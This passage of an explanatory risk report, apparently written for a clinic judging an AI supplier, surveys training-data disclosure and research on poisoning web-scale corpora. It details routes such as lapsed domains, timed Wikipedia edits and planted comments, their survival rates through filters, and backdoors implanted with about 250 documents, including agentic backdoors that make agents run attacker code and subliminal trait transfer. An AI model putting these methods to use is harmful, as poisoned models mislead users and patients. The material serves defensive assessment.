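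Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered public documents for the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89 per cent of cases, then settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and this raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

| Company | Acquisition (of 12) | Properties (of 5) |
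|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 2 each | 1 each |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

The average scores are 31 per cent for data acquisition and 15 per cent for data properties, the lowest of any topic in the index. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to advertise its model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models' weights, but their scores show that this reveals little about the training data.

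The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from a harder test, since the researchers kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made others stricter. But there are other signs of growing secrecy. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to report on themselves in 2024 and only 30 per cent in 2025. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

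*What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) gives firmer support because it applies the same 24 indicators from the index to 41 releases of models with downloadable weights. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Meta named the data sources for the first Llama model and the proportion it took from each, but its reports on later versions gave only broad descriptions or categories. ChatGPT scored the releases first, and both researchers then checked every score against the documents. The study leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude, about which outsiders usually know less.

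### What a buyer learns about Claude and GPT-6 Astra

The index's third edition was still the latest in October 2026, when *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reported on it. That edition covers models from the spring of 2025, and the clinic would want to know about newer ones.

Anthropic describes the training data for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model in a short paragraph on its transparency website. The company says it used a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The mix may include feedback and bug reports from users, and other data that users have allowed the company to train on. Anthropic says it cleaned and filtered the data by several methods, including deduplication and classification. The paragraph names no website, dataset or supplier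 and gives no quantities.

Anthropic (2026) filled in a summary form, required by the European Union, for its slightly older model Claude Opus 5. According to the form, the company's crawlers collected data from March 2024 to July 2026 and may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. A security assessor can use these dates to work out when a planted page would have had to be online for those crawlers to find it.

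In the same form for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked the highest band for both audio and video, which is more than a million hours of each, with no upper limit. OpenAI describes the recordings as publicly available and says it used them partly as transcripts, after filtering for quality and safety. OpenAI is more specific in the form for the earlier GPT-5.5, where it names Common Crawl as a source of text, but it describes the other public datasets only in general terms, such as reference materials, scientific content and source code.

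These statements answer some of the clinic's questions. The models learned from the open web, from other models' output and, in Claude's case, possibly from users' conversations. The companies removed duplicates and ran filters. But the clinic cannot tell from the statements whether one supplier's data is more exposed to poisoning than the other's, or how many pages about warfarin either model learned from. It cannot check the filters either. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI credits some of the model's better behaviour to the composition of the pretraining data. If so, composition affects safety, and a buyer has to take the company's word for the improvement.

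### What open training data makes possible

The Allen Institute publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models. Ul Islam and Zaman give both OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 a score of 17 out of 24. Among models with open weights alone, the highest score is 10 and the average is about 5. This gap is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers used access to data and code to sort the models into groups, but it is still large enough to matter to an assessor. Although the two OLMo versions have equal scores, OLMo 3 gained credit for describing its crawling and the subjects in its data, and no longer received credit for naming the models it depends on.

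When training data is open, researchers can search it for possible causes of a model's behaviour. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model 294,000 questions that required it to choose between people of two ethnicities, and found that it associated Jewish people with good qualities more often than it did Arab people. They then searched C4 for a possible source. Of the emotionally toned words that appeared in the same paragraph as "Jewish", 73 per cent were positive, compared with 66 per cent for "Arab". This makes C4 a plausible cause, but confirming it would require changing the text and retraining the model.

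The institute has built a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in OLMo's training data that match parts of the model's answer word for word. If the clinic used OLMo and a summary contained a dose that was not in the letter, the developers could search the training data for that wording. They might find an outdated leaflet, or a page that somebody had planted. With a closed model, they could only report the error to the supplier.

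A match between a model's output and a training page shows that the model could have learned the words there, not that the page caused the output. A search for exact wording may also miss paraphrases or return thousands of pages for a common phrase. The harmful summary in the earlier example left out the instruction to stop warfarin, so it contained no wrong words to search for. A backdoor is even harder to find because the developers would have to suspect the trigger before they could search for it. If they suspected a particular drug name, for example, they could retrieve every page that mentions it and read the strange ones. Otherwise, they would have to search trillions of tokens for text designed to look ordinary.

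The clinic also cannot simply insist on open data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also reports that the four highest-scoring models on a widely used capability index are closed. A clinic that chose a model for its documented data might get one that makes more mistakes with ordinary letters.

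### Are developers right to withhold the data?

Companies most readily cite competition as their reason for not disclosing training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, a legal commentary, calls the selection and cleaning of data the "secret recipe" of a model, and reports developers' fear that rivals would reconstruct their methods from detailed disclosures. IBM told Wan and colleagues that data processing accounted for about $4 million of the $10 million it spent on one of its Granite models. Yet IBM earned every point for data in the index. It sells mainly to businesses, which may reward openness more than the public does, so its example shows that disclosure is possible, but not that OpenAI could disclose with as little commercial loss.

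Legal exposure is probably as important a reason for withholding this information. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, attribute the growing secrecy partly to a wish to avoid liability. That is understandable, given that Anthropic settled a single lawsuit over its training data for 1.5 billion dollars, but it is a poor reason from the buyer's side. If a supplier's rights to its data are doubtful, a court might restrict the product the buyer depends on, and secrecy keeps the buyer from estimating that risk.

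The security argument deserves more weight. An attacker with a list of websites and crawl dates would know where and when to plant text, and one with a filter's exact rules could more easily write a page that passes it. Disclosing that the data includes Common Crawl gives away far less, because any attacker would have guessed it. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about the theft of model weights. Eight of the thirteen companies describe their protections against it, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not discussing other subjects. Security therefore justifies keeping filter settings and crawl schedules confidential, but not withholding the size of the corpus, its languages or its five largest sources.

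Despite these reasons, withholding training information makes the model harder to assess for everyone who has to do so. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that buyers who can't see how a product was trained judge it mostly by its documentation and by how it performs in front of them. Good performance has the same limits as a clean penetration test, and the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about the company's own alignment tests.

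More disclosure would reduce this problem but not remove it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that listing what is in a dataset does little for accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. C4 supports this argument. Its source, Common Crawl, was publicly known, but researchers could see the effect of the obscenity list only when they had the rule, the text it removed and the text it kept. Even so, audits of complete corpora have been much better at measuring common faults than at finding rare ones. An assessor with full access could say a good deal about personal data, test questions and licences, but much less about whether someone had planted a few hundred pages.

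A company could provide much of that benefit without publishing its training data, by letting an independent auditor run the duplicate counts and searches on the company's premises and release only the results. Until suppliers agree to this, the clinic can ask them what their main sources are, whether they train on customers' text, which other models wrote their synthetic data, and whether anyone outside the company has examined any of it. If a supplier declines to answer, the assessor should record the likelihood of poisoning as unknown. This is easily confused with a low likelihood when the form has no box for "unknown".

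## Whether attackers can get text into training data

The second of the clinic's five probabilities is that poisoned text gets into the training data. For that to happen, an attacker must publish the text, a crawler must collect it, and curation must keep it. An assessor can write this as a product:

expected surviving documents = documents placed × probability crawled × probability kept

The attacker controls the first number, but the other two depend mostly on crawlers and filters that other people run. Most research on poisoning used to assume that an attacker could alter the training data, and measured what happened next.

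### Weak points in well-known datasets

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could be sure of getting data into a training dataset.

The first attack exploits content that changes after a dataset's makers have indexed it. Collections of captioned images are often too large, or too legally awkward, to distribute as files, so their makers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. An address may no longer lead to the image the makers saw. Domain names often lapse, and whoever registers a lapsed name controls what later users download from it. The researchers measured how much of each dataset was on lapsed domains and how much of it someone could control by spending $1,000 on those domains.

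| Dataset | Released | Images | On lapsed domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. Older datasets tend to be more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it was released because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it.

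Buying a lapsed domain lets an attacker poison an image dataset only if people still download the images. Carlini and colleagues registered six lapsed domains for each of the ten datasets in their original study, answered every image request with "not found", and looked for visitors who requested all the listed images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way, and found only a domain speculator serving advertisements.

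The second weakness is that an attacker could time edits to a scheduled snapshot. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers on its live site and instead publishes full copies regularly. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they do keeps the vandalised text permanently. Because the copying followed a regular schedule, an attacker could predict roughly when it would reach a given article. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit history that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5 per cent of English articles into a snapshot. Their estimates for other languages range from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. They concede that account bans and limits on editing would probably prevent an attack on that scale.

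Cryptographic hashes are a well-known remedy for the first weakness. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Six of the datasets now publish hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download program. But the check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as pictures that a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. The makers of LAION-400M therefore left the check optional, and three datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

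For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until moderators had reviewed recent edits. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made two snapshots a month in 2022. It now provides them monthly and directs users to a newer export system. It is unclear whether either change removes the timing weakness.

A reviewer of the study objected that the attack on image datasets works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that SQL injection also works only where programmers have left out a known defence. The reply is fair, since the clinic's developers had left the defence against SQL injection out of their own booking system.

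The clinic can't learn much about its own supplier from either weakness, though. The first mainly affects collections of images, and the second affects Wikipedia, which provides only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind OLMo 3. Most training text comes from ordinary web pages, which, as Carlini and colleagues point out, have no trusted original to compare with and no curator to catch a bad edit.

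### Comments on other people's pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary web pages where visitors can comment on an article or post in a forum. With automated posting software, an attacker could put text on many of these pages without owning any of them or knowing which ones a crawler will visit. Propagandists have long done this to reach human readers, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding material from a pro-Kremlin network of websites in Common Crawl.

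Public comment sections widen the problem because they belong to many site owners, each with their own moderation or none, whereas Wikipedia has a single publisher that can change its snapshot schedule. Common Crawl, which collects these sites' pages, supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3.

To find out how much planted text would reach a corpus, Graf and colleagues devised an analysis called HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the text has passed the step before:

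P(included) = P(page can take a comment) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers estimated the first by searching the code of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for signs of comment software. For the second, they took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced a real comment with a planted question and answer of about 37 words. They then extracted the plain text with the program that Dolma 3's makers use and ran it through Dolma 3's filters. They posted nothing on live websites, but they confirmed on private test sites that a posted comment shows up in the extracted text.

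| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

The three filters together keep 5.5 per cent, so the overall probability of success is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. An attacker who tried pages from the crawl at random would get a comment into the corpus about once in 750 attempts.

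The filters assess whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mainly on the page around it. With their original comments, 7.2 per cent of pages passed the filters, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from 5.5 per cent significant. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This weakens the case for keeping filter rules secret, at least as a defence against planted comments.

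HALFLIFE can also rule out a route. Advertisers also put their own content on other people's pages, so Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Almost all were empty placeholders that a browser would fill later, and none contained a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but none contained text written by an advertiser.

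Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. In a separate test on pages that had already passed the filters, rewriting removed almost all of the artificial material. Random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, and a trigger made of meaningless letters in 6.7 per cent. But a plain claim that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting therefore protects better against crude backdoors than against false statements in ordinary English. The backdoor that worries the clinic falls between these cases, because its trigger is a drug name, which a faithful paraphrase would keep.

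### What the 0.13 per cent leaves out

The first factor is probably too high, because it counts all pages that have comments, and many of those accept comments only from people with an account. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues report that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 per cent, accept them without an account. This percentage is only a rough guide, because the counts do not fit the main text, where 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages is only about 6,200. If it is right, and the attacker posts only where no account is needed, the chance of inclusion falls from 0.13 to 0.03 per cent. An attacker who opens accounts could post on more pages. Spam filters and moderators would lower the chance, but the study could not measure their effect because it posted nothing on real sites.

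The study also omits the chance that a crawler will collect the attacker's comment. Every page in the sample came from Common Crawl, so a crawler had already collected it once, but an attacker needs the crawler to return after the comment appears and before anyone deletes it.

Suppose that an attacker tries 200,000 pages. Of these, 3.4 per cent, or 6,800, have comments. The attacker places 6,800 documents if all of those pages accept the text, or about 1,540 if only 23 per cent do. The probability that curation keeps any given document is 0.719 × 0.055, or just under 4 per cent. The table gives the expected number of surviving documents for three guesses at the missing factor.

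| Probability crawled | 6,800 placed | 1,540 placed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 269 | 61 |
| 50% | 134 | 30 |
| 10% | 27 | 6 |

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in one produces a tenfold error in the answer, even if the others are measured carefully. Such an error can also change the conclusion. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, and only the top left figure exceeds 250. They estimate that getting 250 documents into the training data would take between 100,000 and a million attempted pages, which they consider within the reach of automated commenting.

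These figures are averages, so the actual outcome may be far from them. A developer who strips comments from every page would keep none of the 6,800, while one with lax filters might keep thousands.

Graf and colleagues overstate their result when they compare it with Wikipedia. They write that poisoning 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent of that corpus. To reach that figure, an attacker would have to try to comment on every page in the crawl. The percentages also have different bases, since the first is a share of raw pages and the second is a share of a finished corpus. The number of attempts is a better measure of the danger.

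### Deliberately bad text in a real corpus

Some opponents of AI training run web services that answer crawlers with endless machine-generated nonsense, or with plausible text and code that contain deliberate mistakes. These services are in effect a partial, public test of whether attackers can get text into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of several of them.

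A check of eight web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit found that Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them in the first half of 2026, and no such documents from the other five. One of the five blocked AI crawlers, and another had no record in the archive at all. The probability of being crawled therefore varies too much between sites for one average to describe it.

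The researchers also looked for the text in FineWeb, a published corpus built from Common Crawl. Only one of the three services was running early enough to appear there. They searched two crawls, which contributed more than 443 million documents to FineWeb, and found one page of that service's nonsense. Its timestamp matched the archived copy to the second. The crawl containing that page had captured 34 of the service's pages. The researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters keeps 3.0 per cent of such pages, so about one of the 34 would be expected to remain. This agreement gives some support to the estimation method, but one page in 34 would also be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from about 0.1 to 15 per cent.

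The probability that a filtering pipeline keeps a document also varies widely. Zhang and colleagues ran text with deliberate mistakes through reconstructions of three published pipelines. One kept 0.1 per cent of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0 per cent, and C4's kept 50.8 per cent. At those rates, if a crawler collected 10,000 such documents, the pipelines would keep on average 10, 1,300 and 5,080 of them, respectively.

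None of the pipelines removed text for being wrong, because their filters responded only to its form. Three people checked a sample by hand and found at least one error, such as a false fact or faulty logic, in 70 per cent of the text documents. The researchers also tested three sets of poisoned examples from earlier studies, and each passed at nearly the same rate as its clean counterpart. A published pipeline for computer code kept 93.6 per cent of the faulty files and 95.0 per cent of ordinary ones. That result assumes that somebody has uploaded the faulty code to a public repository, where the pipeline gets its code.

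### Commercial pipelines

All these measurements use public crawls and published filters. The clinic's supplier probably has its own crawlers and keeps its filters to itself.

The few developers who describe their methods differ a good deal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 245 billion raw pages from outside suppliers and a selected part of Common Crawl, which the developers converted to text with their own program. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion, or 40 per cent. In *CuraWeb* (2026), which combines twelve years of Common Crawl, the same step left 22 per cent of 185 billion documents. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicates made no difference to their planted comments, but they worked with a single crawl, so their result may not hold for a collection that spans years.

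The clinic is asking about pages on one drug, but the 3.4 per cent is an average over the whole web. Health websites may allow comments less often or moderate them more strictly. The last factor would probably change too, because Dolma 3's quality filter applies a different threshold to each topic.

A supplier could replace most of these guesses with measurements by inserting harmless test comments into stored copies of pages about medicines and running its real pipeline on them. It could then tell customers what share of the comments survived without revealing any of its filter rules. To lower that share, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and comparing successive copies of a page to find text that visitors added between crawls.

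## How much poisoned text changes a model

The third of the clinic's five probabilities is the chance that enough poisoned text gets into the training data to change the model. Until 2025, researchers usually measured the amount needed as a share of the data, which implied that larger datasets are harder to poison. If an attacker must poison 0.1 per cent of the text, a developer who doubles the dataset also doubles the number of pages the attacker has to plant. Debar and colleagues relied partly on this reasoning when they judged that an attacker would struggle to damage a model overall, but they did not apply it to attacks on one narrow subject.

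### Poisoning a tenth of a per cent

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of poisoning a fixed share of the training data in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of which were poison. The poison consisted of invented conversations that taught one of four behaviours. They then put the models through post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. The models first imitated good answers and then learned to favour the better of two answers.

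| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating the text of a private prompt | Yes | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Favouring one product, or one false fact, over another | No | Persisted |

The last behaviour affects everyone who asks about the subject. One finished chatbot answered that California is larger than Texas and gave false areas for both. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed because ordinary safety training overwrote it, although the trigger still disrupted the models' replies. The researchers suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

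The gibberish attack still worked when poison made up 0.001 per cent of the training text, or one token in 100,000. But every model was trained on the same amount of text, so a larger share of poison always meant more poisoned documents, and the experiment could not show which of the two mattered.

### The same 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model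 and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every training run three times, producing 72 models in total.

The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

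The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. An attacker would need about 155,000 such documents, roughly 600 times as many, to make up 0.1 per cent.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
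| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The researchers' explanation is that larger models are trained on more clean text but also learn more from each example, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250. The number an attacker needs could therefore have risen from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without being detected. Even a rise of that size would help a defender little. If it continued up to the 14 trillion training examples that McGraw mentions, and each example were one token, the attacker would need only about 660 documents. The models also acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, which suggests that the true rise is smaller.

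Graf and colleagues compared their planted comments with the figure of 250 poisoned documents, but their comments were about 37 words long, while the documents behind that figure averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, on a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poison between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch (the texts a model processes before each adjustment of its weights) made the attack less efficient. They think a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

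They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but to comply when a trigger phrase followed. An equation fitted to the results gives the success rate in terms of *n*, the number of examples in the dataset, and *β*, the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For a success rate of 80 per cent, *β* is about 30 in a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so an attacker needs about four more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would also fit the results. In a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the switch to German took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

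### Damage to the model as a whole

The older assumption does hold for general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

In Halder and colleagues' runs, the damage *Δ* shrank with the poisoned share *ε*, approximately following a power law, *Δ* ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*. A simple argument suggests that *a* should be 2. Training brings the weights close to a point where the error is lowest. A little poison shifts them by a distance proportional to *ε*, and near that point the error rises with the square of the distance. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute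 to the large influence of rare examples in language data. Both *C* and *a* were higher in larger models.

Debar and colleagues were right that a small share of poisoned text does little general damage to a model. This helps an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor. A few hundred documents can teach a model one response to one trigger while changing its other behavior so little that ordinary quality tests will miss the backdoor. Souly and colleagues ran standard tests on a poisoned model and found no significant difference from the original.

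### Looking for 250 documents

An auditor with access to the training data would have to read a very large random sample to have a good chance of finding the poison. Suppose the 260 billion tokens are divided into 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of these documents are poisoned. A sample that covers a fraction *f* of the documents misses every poisoned one with probability (1 − f)^250. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one, *f* has to be about 1.2 per cent, or 3.1 million documents. At three minutes each, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 75 years to read them.

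Someone reading a sample of the training data must also recognise the poisoned documents in it. A reader who spots only one in ten would need a sample ten times as large. Gibberish is easy to notice, but a page containing a false statement about a drug may look like any other page about medicine. A computer program could read the sample much faster than a person, but it would also need a way to recognise poisoned documents.

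### Poisoned medical text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the clinic's situation. Alber and colleagues replaced part of The Pile, one of the open corpora that Elazar and colleagues audited, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical errors. In one test at this share, 2,000 false articles about vaccines among 100 billion tokens raised harmful output by 4.8 per cent. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the benchmarks commonly used for medical models.

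The attack used no trigger, so anyone who asked about the subject could get a wrong answer. The effect was modest, whereas a gibberish backdoor works nearly every time. For a clinic, a small rise in errors may be harder to detect than a complete failure.

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that does not depend on finding the poisoned text. A program extracts the medical claims from a model's answer and flags any that are not supported by a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. The program caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. F1 combines the proportion of errors caught with the proportion of flags that are correct, so the two figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

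Such a check would help the clinic catch a summary that recommends a drug for the wrong disease. But it compares the summary with general medical knowledge, and most of the clinic's errors would be mismatches between a summary and the letter it was based on. The summary that left out the instruction to stop warfarin, for example, contained no false claim to look up.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

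Later training may weaken a backdoor created by poisoned text. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They could not explain why the rates differed. In fine-tuning, training on enough clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

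Souly and colleagues also gave the poisoned models simulated safety training, in which the models learned to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in the pretrained model, and 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the training targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor cannot do. The researchers say they have not assessed whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

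Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the longer test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. Post-training included both of the steps that Zhang and colleagues had used, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at practice tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

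One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything further. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
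|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as one makes the attack look more reliable than it is in a single use. A success rate of 92.7 per cent over 32 attempts is compatible with a rate of only 8 per cent per attempt. That is enough for an attacker who needs to break into a company once. At the clinic, the relevant rate is the one per attempt, because the model normally summarises each letter once.

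The company name is the more worrying trigger for the clinic, because a drug name would work in the same way. File paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text set off the backdoor about as often as those that had. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poisoned text. After post-training, sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour succeeded only 3.2 per cent of the time in the largest model. Ordinary documents that mentioned the rule as a fact had a success rate of 92.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but do not correct a false belief. Ordinary prose is also harder to filter out, as Graf and colleagues found when they had a language model rewrite web pages.

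The experiment also limits what anyone can conclude from the figure of 250. A share of 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 short documents here. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 for the rare string, success in the largest model fell from 20.0 to 1.4 per cent, and with 50,000 documents it was only 0.8 per cent. They trained one model at each of these lower shares and attribute the lower success with more documents to chance. They did not test the company name at these shares. The number of documents an attacker needs seems likely to vary with the behaviour, even if for gibberish it hardly varies with the size of the dataset.

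### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In the examples so far, the poisoned text has contained what the model learns from it, at least for a reader who knows what to look for. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the procedure. The researcher instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats, then has it continue lists of random numbers. A program discards any reply containing anything but numbers. The researcher fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the remaining replies, and the student often begins to name the cat as its favourite animal. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students in such experiments even bring up the animal in answers to everyday questions.

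Nobody could find the preference by reading the numbers. An auditor would have to know which model wrote them and what instructions it had. The clinic therefore has a security reason to ask its supplier which models produced its synthetic data.

Cloud and colleagues found the original effect when the teacher and the student started from the same base model, but it almost disappeared when they trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start with the same weights, an adjustment that makes the student imitate the teacher's output also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's have moved. An attacker would therefore need a teacher related to the target. A company that trains a new model on the output of an older one may meet this condition by accident.

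Later experiments have produced conflicting results about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it occurred with LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged, but vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent when given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9 per cent when given none.

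Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless obtained the effect while training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. They also found that it can occur between models with different starting weights, training data or designs, though much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of the students showed a stronger preference for the animal than every student in the comparison group. Among those, the typical probability of naming the animal rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent of students passed that test, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. All of this evidence concerns small models and harmless preferences.

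In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to ordinary text. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions briefly. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed a detectable liking for it, which left replies such as "59°" to a question about temperature. In most cases, models from other families still developed the preference when trained on these replies. The team also tested eleven defences that examine or alter the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. One defence used a language model, told exactly how the attack worked, to remove suspicious answers, and another rewrote every answer.

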